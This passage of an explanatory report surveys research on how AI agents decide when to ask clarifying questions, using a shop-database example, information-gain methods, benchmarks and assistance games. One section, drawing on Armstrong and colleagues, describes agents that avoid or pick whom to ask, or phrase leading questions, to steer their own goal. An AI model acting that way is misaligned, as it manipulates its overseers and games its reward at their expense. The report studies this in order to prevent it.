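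- rewards, such as 10 for a correct removal, −20 for a wrong one and −1 for each question.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees the observations but not the state. It therefore keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every reply. A full solution gives the best action for any set of probabilities the agent might reach, so a question gets credit for the later questions that it makes worthwhile. (An assistance game has similar ingredients, but treats the person as a second player with the same goal.)

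Full solutions are rarely practical for conversations. With only ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, the next three questions and answers could go 5,760 ways. Most methods for language models therefore look one question ahead.

### Generating the possibilities with a language model

The shop example supplied the readings, probabilities and costs, but a language model has to generate most of these itself. Dong and colleagues have the model state a probability for each possible intent and write a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. The model then predicts how the user would answer under each intent. To estimate how an answer would change its probabilities, it adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and states them again.

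The researchers tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct guess among 100 animals earned a reward of 1, and a correct diagnosis among 15 conditions earned 10. The main alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. That threshold doesn't change with the stakes, so it has to be adjusted for each task and each penalty for asking. Without any adjustment, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best adjusted alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The researchers still had to supply the rewards and the penalty for each question.

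Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use information gain instead. They suspected that language models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions, since their training text contains relatively few clarifying questions. Their method therefore has the model write out possible solutions and uses them to compare the questions:

1. The model generates several solutions that fit the request so far.
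2. It generates several candidate questions.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. A simple calculation scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the solutions.
5. The model asks the question with the highest score.
6. It adds the answer to the request as a new requirement, and repeats the process.

One example is a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. Suppose the model writes four programs. The first returns true or false, the second returns the item's position or nothing, the third returns the position or stops with an error, and the fourth returns a list of all positions. Asking whether the function should return only true or false separates the first program from the other three, which gains 0.81 bits of information. Asking what should happen if the item appears twice gains 1.5 bits, because the second and third programs both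 return the first position and the other two each do something different. All four programs behave differently if the item is missing, so the model asks what should happen then, which gains two bits and identifies the program.

The calculation treats every solution as equally likely, so the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the solutions most evenly. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose equal weights because a model's own probabilities reflect what people usually want, which may not be what a particular user wants.

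They tested the choice on a guessing game with 15 animals. The guesser asked ten yes-or-no questions, choosing each from five candidates on the basis of 20 possible animals. It then ranked ten guesses, and scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was not on the list. The average scores after ten questions were:

| How the model chose its question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
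|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question directly | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one by its own judgment | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain, equal weights | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Information gain, the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Equal weights did best with all three models. Using the model's own probabilities, the calculation did worse than asking directly in two of three cases, so the formula helps only if its numbers are reasonable. GPT-4o-mini did almost as well by picking among its five questions without calculation, which suggests that better models need this help less.

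The code experiments point the other way. There, a question was a test case. In the yes-or-no version, the model proposed an input and an output, and the overseer confirmed or rejected the pair. In the open version, the model proposed only the input and the overseer supplied the output. A correct reference program played the overseer, so the answers were always right. The table gives the percentage of generated programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions, for the strongest and weakest of the four models on each set of problems:

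| Problems and model | Yes-or-no, asked directly | Yes-or-no, information gain | Open, asked directly | Open, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (simpler), Llama 3 70B | 78.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| APPS (competition level), GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| APPS, Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 50.7 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the method helps capable models less. GPT-4o-mini fits that pattern on the simpler problems, where it gained at most two points, but on the competition problems it gained about 12 points with either kind of question, more than any other model. Room for improvement may therefore matter more than the model's ability. Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to ambiguity, since a worked example can also help a model follow instructions that were already clear.

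With 20 solutions and five questions, the method takes about 125 model calls to choose one question in the animal game, by the paper's count, compared with one call for asking directly. The code experiment needs fewer calls because running the programs answers the questions. The method does not determine whether the request is ambiguous or when to stop asking.

### Keeping track of what is still uncertain

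Active Task Disambiguation generates new solutions for every question. BALAR, built by Echarghaoui and colleagues, instead keeps a table of how likely each possibility is and updates it through the conversation. For example, when a patient reports headaches, a language model first lists what could matter for the diagnosis, such as whether the pattern is acute, chronic or episodic. It labels each possibility "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely". It then writes questions and labels how likely each answer would be under each possibility.

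An ordinary program converts the labels into probabilities and does the rest of the arithmetic. If "likely" counted three times as much as "unlikely", for instance, two possibilities with those labels would get 75% and 25%. The program picks the question with the highest information gain. The patient answers in their own words, the language model matches the reply to one of the expected answers, and the program updates the table.

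BALAR can also extend the table. Suppose it needs to remove two more bits of uncertainty and can ask only five more questions, but its best question gains only 0.2 bits. Five such questions would gain about one bit, so its current list is unlikely to be enough. It then has the language model propose another factor, such as blood pressure, and new questions about it.

The tests used 100 detective cases, 100 puzzles and 140 medical cases, with a language model playing the suspects, puzzle-setter or patient. Each method could ask up to 25 questions. With Qwen2.5-32B as the agent, BALAR's relative gains over the best alternative were 14.6% on the detective cases, 38.5% on the puzzles and 30.5% on the medical cases. It reached the right diagnosis in 73.6% of the medical cases, compared with 83.6% for a model that had all the patient's information from the start.

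These figures use the settings that worked best on the test cases themselves, as do the published results for the alternatives. When Echarghaoui and colleagues chose BALAR's settings on separate cases, it stayed ahead in four of six comparisons. Removing one part at a time gives better evidence about why it works. With ten questions, the full system diagnosed 67.9% of the medical cases correctly. Accuracy fell to 61.4% when the language model picked the next question itself, to 52.1% when the choice was random, and to 58.6% when the system couldn't add new factors. Having the right possibilities in the table mattered at least as much as choosing questions well.

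BALAR's choices can also serve as training examples. Llama 3.1 8B, asked to question a patient 25 times, typically produced only two or three different questions. After training on BALAR's conversations, it typically produced five to seven. A separate model that read Llama's conversations diagnosed 67.5% of cases correctly before the training and 72.9% to 75.6% after it, depending on the training method.

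### How well models find out what a user wants

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) use the POMDP to design a test, not as a problem for the models to solve. The hidden state includes the task a simulated user really has in mind and how much of it the user has worked out so far. The model sees only the conversation. At each turn it can write to the user or announce that it is ready to start the task, which ends the conversation.

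In one case, the user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the model ranks 15 possible tasks in a separate conversation, so that the list can't give it hints in the main one. The model succeeds if it ranks the right task first when it decides to start. It does not have to carry out the task, so the test measures its ability to find out what the user wants separately from its ability to do it.

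Across 14 models, the average success rate with vague requests was 22.0% for shopping, 27.6% for professional work and 32.2% for computer tasks in a terminal. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are behind the best models of late 2026. They ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning might have improved their questions.

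The GPT-5.4 models decided too early, within about two turns in every setting, and the largest found the right product 12.9% of the time. But longer conversations did not guarantee success. Qwen3.5-9B took between six and nine turns on average and found the right product 15.8% of the time, while the larger Qwen3.5-35B found it 53.9% of the time.

Fifty people took the model's place in the shopping task, with more specific requests and five products. They succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. With so few sessions, their lead over the best model could be chance. A more informative result is that the models' median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5% when Dai and colleagues gave them the conversations that people had conducted. The models could work out what the user wanted from good answers, but their own questions had not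 drawn out those answers.

For some models, the researchers also recorded how confident the ranking was. They called a model "confidently wrong" if it started on the wrong task with less uncertainty than in the median conversation, and "honestly uncertain" if it did so with more. Larger models were not reliably better at avoiding confident errors. On the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-9B, but was also confidently wrong more often (17.9% of the time versus 4.8%).

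Training on the shopping task changed confidence more than success. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 15.2% to 23.6% and cut the share of confidently wrong conversations from 53.0% to 18.8%. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in honest uncertainty rather than in success. This is an improvement if the model or the software around it asks again when the model is uncertain, but in these conversations the model had already decided to start.

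### Disagreement between models as a sign that a question is needed

A model that is confidently wrong will not ask for information. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) therefore looks for uncertainty outside the model, by comparing five different models' answers to the same request. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all five models give much the same answer to "Recommend some coffee shops", the entropy is zero. If one differs, it is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). The threshold for asking is 0.45, so one different answer is enough to trigger a question.

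A reasoning model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and another model resolves any conflict between the two signals. For requests that need clarification, a model writes three questions and simulates the user's answer to each. The five models answer the original request again with each simulated answer included, and the system keeps the question that reduces their disagreement most. This roughly approximates information gain, because it uses one simulated answer per question instead of averaging over the possible answers.

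The whole procedure takes up to 25 model calls per request, so Yang and colleagues use it only to produce about 10,000 training examples. A single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns from these when to ask and what to ask. They compare the result with ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples. The table shows how often each made the right decision about whether to ask:

| Test set | Requests that need a question | CLAIM | ClariLM |
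|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test set | 61.9% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| IN3 (vague instructions for agents) | 88.0% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| CLAMBER (general requests) | 50.0% | 65.2% | 64.2% |

CLAIM does about as well as ClariLM with a twelfth of the training examples. But a system that always asks would get the scores in the second column, which are slightly higher than CLAIM's on IN3 and only 15 points lower on CLAMBER.

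Choosing questions by their effect on disagreement helped more clearly. Without reinforcement learning, models trained on questions chosen this way asked about the right missing detail in 55.2%, 71.6% and 62.3% of cases on the three test sets, compared with 43.1%, 50.5% and 45.0% for models trained on questions chosen without this step. All of these results concern a single question at the start of a conversation. Extending the method to several turns would require tracking earlier answers and planning later questions.

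### Where the estimates go wrong

Every calculation in this section starts from a list of what the overseer might want, and that list may omit what the overseer actually wants. Suppose the manager means expired trial accounts, but the agent has thought only of the purchase rule. The agent then gives that rule a probability of 1, and the formula gives every question about the definition a value of zero, even though this is when asking would help most. The animal and medical tasks in the tests by Dong and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they supply the full list of possible answers.

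Generating more varied possibilities helps identify when a question is needed. In CLAIM's data, 88% of the IN3 requests needed a question. Sampling several answers from a single model suggested one for 34% of the requests, and comparing five models suggested one for 73%. But models trained on similar text can still miss the same possibilities. BALAR's ability to add factors does not fully solve this, because BALAR adds them only when uncertainty remains, and its table may already point firmly to a wrong answer.

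The list can also fill up with possibilities that earlier answers have ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often suggested such possibilities, and that this got worse as the conversation went on. The model also tended to become too sure too early. Their system has the model check each possibility against every earlier answer, discards those that conflict, and gives the rest equal weight. Combining this with choosing questions by information gain raised the success rate in games of 20 questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points, compared with only prompting the model to ask questions.

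Giving each reading equal weight avoids relying on a model's poor probabilities, but it also discards good ones. If the two readings of "inactive" had equal weight, the agent would expect deleting anything to do more harm than good, even if the company's files strongly favoured one reading. Calculating the value of information requires actual probabilities, and small errors in them can change the decision. With the shop's original payoffs, asking is worth $30 \times (1 - p)$ when the agent gives the likelier reading a probability $p$ of at least two-thirds. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the agent should ask at 96% and go ahead at 97%. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 70% sure will value the question at 0.3 instead of 9, and delete the records without asking.

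The burden of the question is hard to estimate for a different reason. Someone has to express the manager's time in the same units as the deleted records, and researchers usually pick a constant. In the reward that Dai and colleagues used, moving the right task up one place in the ranking was worth about as much as five turns of conversation, but real users might value their time quite differently. The burden also depends on when the question arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that recovering from a badly timed one takes extra effort.

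A rough estimate is often good enough when the stakes are high. Suppose a correct removal saves the manager an hour of work, so each point in the shop example is worth six minutes. The question is then worth 54 minutes of the manager's time if the deletion is permanent and about 20 minutes if the agent can undo it, so a two-minute reply is worthwhile in both cases. If the question interrupts a meeting and takes up half an hour of the manager's time, the agent should ask only if the deletion is permanent.

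## Why a model would ask at all

A valuable answer gives a model a reason to ask only if the model is trying to do what the overseer wants. Suppose the shop's agent has a fixed goal of deleting every customer with no purchase in 12 months. The manager's definition of "inactive" is no use to it, because its success doesn't depend on what the manager means. If its goal is instead to do what the manager wants, its success depends on that definition, so it has a reason to find out the definition even if nobody has told it to ask questions.

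This argument has four premises:

- The model's goal is whatever the overseer wants.
- The model is uncertain what that is.
- The overseer's answers are evidence about it.
- Asking is an action, and it has a cost.

A model that picks the action with the highest expected payoff will ask whenever it expects the answer to raise its payoff by more than asking lowers it. If asking doesn't lower the payoff, the answer can't leave the model worse off in expectation, because the model can ignore it and do what it had planned. With the shop's original payoffs and a deduction of 1 for asking, the agent expects 9 from asking and 1 from guessing, so it asks. It would not ask if it were already certain what the manager wanted, or if the manager's replies were unrelated to that. If there were no deduction for asking, the agent would have no reason to skip even trivial questions.

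### The assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model built on these premises. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who helped develop it, describes it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as having two players, a person and an AI system, that share a goal. The person knows the goal, and the AI system has to learn about it by interacting with the person.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by its states, the actions open to each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a set of possible goals. Chance picks the starting state and the goal $\theta$, and only the person sees $\theta$. At each step $t$ both players act, and both receive the same reward $r_t$, which depends on the state, the two actions and $\theta$. Together they try to maximise

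$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the players' rules for choosing actions. The person's rule can depend on $\theta$, but the assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far.

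In the shop, a question is an action by the assistant that leaves the database unchanged, and the reply is an action by the person that depends on $\theta$, so the definition needs no separate rule for questions. If the person's policy is fixed, the game becomes a POMDP in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state and the replies are observations. The best policy therefore asks whenever asking raises the expected total reward, including when two questions are useful only together.

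Treating the person as a player, which a POMDP doesn't do, lets us model their choice to teach the agent. A manager who knows that the agent is learning has a reason to give a more informative reply, for example by adding which database to use. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that such teaching can be much more efficient than having the agent imitate a person who isn't trying to teach.

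### Asking in the middle of the work

A model could also first learn what the overseer wants and then act on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares this two-stage design, called reward learning, with a single policy that learns and acts throughout. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah illustrates the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

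A two-stage system cannot make this plan because its first part estimates what Alice wants, and its second part acts on that estimate and cannot ask anything further. It must either leave the crust until Alice is home or guess the filling. The single policy can postpone the question because its plan allows for a later answer. The shop's agent could do the same by backing up the database and writing the deletion script for both definitions before interrupting the manager.

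The single policy can also leave out questions that don't affect its work. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner eats dinner, then what colour to paint the house, and where the owner would like to hide if aliens landed. Each answer gives information about what the owner wants, so a system that is only learning preferences at that stage has a reason to ask all three questions. A policy that also plans its own actions can predict that it won't need the answer about aliens, and can postpone that question until the answer becomes relevant.

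A third advantage is that the assistant can use what it observes in the same attempt, without asking. If the person starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the assistant can infer that they are making one and fetch a mixing bowl straight away. With reward learning, it would use that observation only in a later attempt.

People often suggested to Shah that alternating between the stages would be enough, with perhaps ten steps of learning, then ten of acting. He and his co-authors argue that it wouldn't be, because the two parts still don't exchange information. The learning part has no information about which preferences the coming actions will depend on, and the acting part's plans don't account for answers that may come later. Mathematically, reward learning is an assistance game in which all the communication must happen before any of the work. The single policy can do anything the two-stage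 system can, so the best single policy is at least as good.

That comparison assumes perfect agents. The paper analyzes what the best policy would do, but not how to find it. Shah notes that finding it is computationally intractable in general, as with other POMDPs.

### An assistant that learns by building

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether approximate solutions can be good enough. They built a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the plan. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position can hold one of ten types of block. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. Correctly placing or removing a block earns both players a point, and doing so incorrectly loses them a point.

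A standard reinforcement learning method called PPO barely helped. Laidlaw and colleagues think that it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a score that also depended on what the person did. Their own method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the rewards and the person's next actions, and then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The assistants worked with a simulated builder that imitates human players, on houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

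| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the builder | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They found it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by a process like the early stages of language model training, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls one block too high, and when the person removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

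The assistant could only move, place a block, remove a block or do nothing, so it could not ask questions. The results therefore show that a system can learn a complicated goal from what a person does and act usefully before it is certain, but not that it would ask well. Laidlaw and colleagues also knew the correct plan for every house, so they could score the assistant against the true goal during training. A developer who wanted to train an office agent this way would need a large collection of real goals and a realistic model of how people pursue them.

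The paper also argues that the usual training of language models discourages questions. If people rate one response at a time, a question looks like an incomplete response, because its benefit comes only in the next one. With the shop's payoffs, asking yields 9 over the whole conversation, compared with 1 for guessing. But just after asking, the agent has achieved nothing and has used some of the manager's time, while a guess has a 70% chance of finishing the job. The argument comes from earlier research, and the Minecraft experiments do not test it. Raters who understand what a question is for might score it highly anyway, and developers can score whole conversations instead.

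### What repeated interaction can guarantee

There is no proof that AssistanceZero will work elsewhere. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that a person and an assistant repeat $T$ times. In each round, the person privately learns their preference for that round and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see a shared reward between 0 and 1.

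The players begin without a common language, so the person has to act in ways that both get the task done and show the assistant what is needed. For example, a manager might put documents into different folders while the assistant learns which folder means "archive" and which means "send to the accountant". There are too many pairs of policies to find the best one by trying them all. With only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs.

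The paper measures success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

$$\text{regret} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, $\pi_H^{(t)}$ and $\pi_A^{(t)}$ are the policies the players use in that round, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best total that they aim for. The algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, with a regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code in advance, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the same improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds. If RP and NP are different, as is widely assumed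 in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63%.

The person has to follow an algorithm too. The algorithm works out a good pair of policies, plays the person's half, and changes plan rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. Real managers don't behave like this, and a mismatch can be serious. Hadfield-Menell found that when a person uses their actions purely as a code, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant interprets the code differently. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. The person's preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to anything the assistant did.

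### When a mistake cannot be undone

A small average shortfall doesn't make a model safe if one of its mistakes deletes a company's database and its backups. If each of 1,000 jobs has a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a disaster, the chance that all 1,000 avoid it is only 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore has the agent maximise the product of these chances instead of their average.

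At each step, the agent sees an input, such as the details of a job, and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor replies with the action they would take in this case. The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps, minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

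where $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the chance that action $y$ is safe for input $x$ at step $t$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $y_t$ is what the agent does. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as $T$ grows.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This can happen when the inputs fall into many groups and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help in the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

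Their algorithm succeeds under additional assumptions. It has a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each one a weight. At each step:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and looks at the action it proposes.
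3. It looks for a similar recorded input for which the mentor took that same action.
4. If there is one, it goes ahead. If there isn't, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

Because of the weights, the agent rarely differs from the mentor. When it does, the comparison with recorded inputs limits the harm, since an action the mentor took in a very similar case should be almost as safe in this one.

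How quickly the guarantee takes effect depends on $n$, the number of quantities that describe each input. The regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of requests grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, over a million steps an agent would ask on 10% of the steps and have a regret of 0.01 if $n = 1$, but would ask on 72% of the steps and have a regret of 0.52 if $n = 10$. An agent in a complicated setting might therefore ask for help most of the time for a very long period before the guarantee ensured low regret.

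The assumption about similar inputs is also demanding. A command to delete a test database may differ by one word from a command to delete the real one. The guarantee still applies if the agent measures similarity in a way that puts these two commands far apart. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. The agent becomes only about as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is careless.

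The help in this theory resembles a label request more than a query, since the mentor gives the right action for one case. The bounds don't account for a manager who states a general rule, such as "never touch the production database". A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. The agent must also earn a high reward, which avoiding disaster alone doesn't ensure. Its total regret and number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so their averages per step approach zero.

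### Certainty about the wrong goal

An assistant that has learned the right goal should become certain of it and stop asking. The danger is that an assistant can become just as certain of a wrong goal. If it gives the true goal zero probability at the start, it cannot learn that goal from any number of answers. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely if its model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about.

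An assistant can also become too certain by trusting the answers too much. The shop's agent begins with a probability of 0.7 for the purchase rule and 0.3 for closed accounts. Suppose it asks, and the manager says "closed accounts". If the agent believes that the manager is right 99% of the time, its probability for closed accounts rises to about 98%, high enough for it to start deleting without asking again. But if the manager is right only 70% of the time, the agent should not delete anything yet.

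The overseer may not know the answer either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a person who is still finding out what they like. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, the robot chooses that option or another, and the person sees how good the choice was. A robot that assumes the person already knows what they want will pick whatever they have suggested most often. If the person always suggests what has worked best so far, the pair can then get stuck on a worse option forever. For example, a manager who first tried weekly reports might keep getting them and never discover that daily ones were more useful.

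A robot that allows for this learning tries some options on the person's behalf, watches what they suggest afterwards, and then settles on the best one. Chan and colleagues prove that this can work for anyone who suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. They also find that the people who do best alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does poorly alone, but the robot can work out from each suggestion exactly how the last round went. Together, this person and the right robot can do as well as is theoretically possible.

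### Gaining by steering the answer

In an assistance game, the goal exists before the assistant asks about it, and an answer only reveals it. Some training methods instead let the answer itself determine how the model is scored. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can reward a model for manipulating or avoiding the answer.

In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. In the simulated version, an agent on a small grid can collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. Until the agent asks, the scoring treats the two goals as equally likely.

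If the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", it can score at most 0.7 by asking. If it goes straight for the money without asking, it scores 4.9, which is half of 10, less a 0.1 penalty for the turn. It therefore learns to avoid its parents, even though it scores −0.1 under the goal they would have given it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent goes to the mother, in effect choosing its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

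A language model could do something similar through its wording. Suppose the two meanings of "inactive" are equally likely, and the agent's score depends on satisfying whichever one the manager states. Deleting by purchase date is easy and scores 10, while finding closed accounts is harder and scores 6. A neutral question gives an average score of 8. If "You mean no purchases in 12 months, right?" gets a yes 90% of the time, whatever the manager meant, the average rises to 9.6. The leading question scores better even though it makes the agent more likely to delete the wrong customers.

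Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this. A learning process is unriggable if the goal that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's observations merely help it to work out what those facts are:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

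Here $R$ is the goal, $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible state of the world, including what each parent would say. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse holds only if the agent considers a rich enough set of possible worlds.

The weaker condition still allows bad questions. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent cannot push the result towards banking. But it asks the father because he is nearer. If only the mother's opinion counts, the agent earns an average of 2.45 by asking him, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asks her.

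Their remedy is to define the goal by what the answer would have been if the agent had behaved in a standard way. In the grid, the goal is the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. In the shop, it could be the definition the manager would have given in reply to a neutral question. A leading question could still get a different reply, but it would no longer change what counts as success. But someone has to specify the standard behaviour in advance, and the agent has to estimate a reply it may never receive. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Developers generally want to keep that ability so they can correct mistakes.

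### Where language models differ

Developers do not train today's language models by solving assistance games. They adjust a network until its responses score well, and the network may learn to score well without estimating what the overseer probably wants or how much an answer would help. The four premises therefore describe a way to design a model but don't predict that an existing model will ask. The GPT-5.4 models that started work within about two turns, usually on the wrong product, had no built-in calculation of whether asking would help.

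Training on human feedback could still produce a model that behaves as the theory recommends. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and says that learning from human feedback could lead to either two-stage or integrated behaviour. Which one it produces depends on what the training rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying assistance games to language models in place of the usual human feedback stage, but their experiments cover only the building game.

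## Recognising that task information is missing

Even when asking would help, a model must first notice that it lacks information. The shop's agent may read "remove inactive customers", find a column with the date of each customer's last order, and start deleting without considering what else "inactive" could mean.

### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory requirements

A requirement is missing if the overseer never stated it, ambiguous if the overseer's words fit several readings, and contradictory if the overseer's instructions cannot all hold. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test for agents that researchers at the company Scale AI published in April 2026, contains all three:

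| Kind of gap | Example from the shop | Example from HiL-Bench | Share of HiL-Bench gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The manager doesn't say how long to keep unpaid invoices | Count "quick pit stops", with no time limit for "quick" | 42% |
| Ambiguous | "Inactive" could mean no recent purchase or a closed account | Select "countries in the Middle East", which people list differently | 36% |
| Contradictory | The manager wants closed accounts removed, but the manager's standing rules say to keep them for seven years | Report on northern California schools, but the schools named are in the south | 22% |

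These gaps call for different questions. If a word is ambiguous, the agent can ask the manager to choose between two readings. If a value is missing, the agent may have no options to offer and need to ask an open question, such as how long the shop keeps unpaid invoices. If two instructions contradict each other, the agent needs to ask which one takes priority.

In the AM-Bench tests by Huang and colleagues, agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. With full instructions, they finished the task and kept to its constraints in 76.5% of runs. That rate fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. It was 27.8% for ambiguous context and 19.4% for missing context, and 33.7% for ambiguous constraints and zero for missing ones. An agent can sometimes guess what an ambiguous instruction means, but it has less to go on when information is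 missing. The zero also reflects the test's design, which held agents to constraints they had not been told about.

### Looking before asking

An agent can find some missing information by itself, for example by searching the company's files for a definition of "inactive". If it asks a manager questions that the files already answer, the manager will reasonably doubt that the agent is useful.

The agent's search may still not settle the question. For example, it might find an old script in which a former employee counted customers as inactive after 18 months. The script is evidence of how the company once used the word, but the former employee has no say over today's deletion. A file can establish what a column contains, but it can only suggest what the manager wants, unless the manager wrote it or has adopted it as policy.

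The agent also has to decide when to stop looking, because it usually can't tell whether the answer exists anywhere in the files. Searching for something that isn't there uses a lot of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents used an average of 106,900 tokens per run when they had full instructions, 181,100 when the context was ambiguous and 166,000 when it was missing. They succeeded far less often in the last two cases.

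HiL-Bench is designed to remove this difficulty. Each planted gap must have one definite answer that appears nowhere in the agent's files and that the agent could not guess. Common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, don't qualify because an experienced programmer would guess them. The gap must also prevent a correct solution, and resolving it must not reveal the answer to another. The researchers checked that reference models solved at most 5% of the tasks without asking, and that at least one model came close to 90% when it had all the answers. Because asking is always the right response to a planted gap, the scores are easy to interpret, but the benchmark doesn't test the harder judgement of when to stop searching.

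### Gaps that appear once work has begun

Looking at the data also shows the agent what to ask. "Inactive" may seem clear until the agent opens the customer table and finds accounts marked "dormant", "closed" and "trial expired". The agent thinks to ask about unpaid invoices only when it sees that the invoices are linked to the customer records. Even with an obviously vague phrase like "quick pit stops", the agent has to check the data and the accompanying documents to know that nobody has defined "quick".

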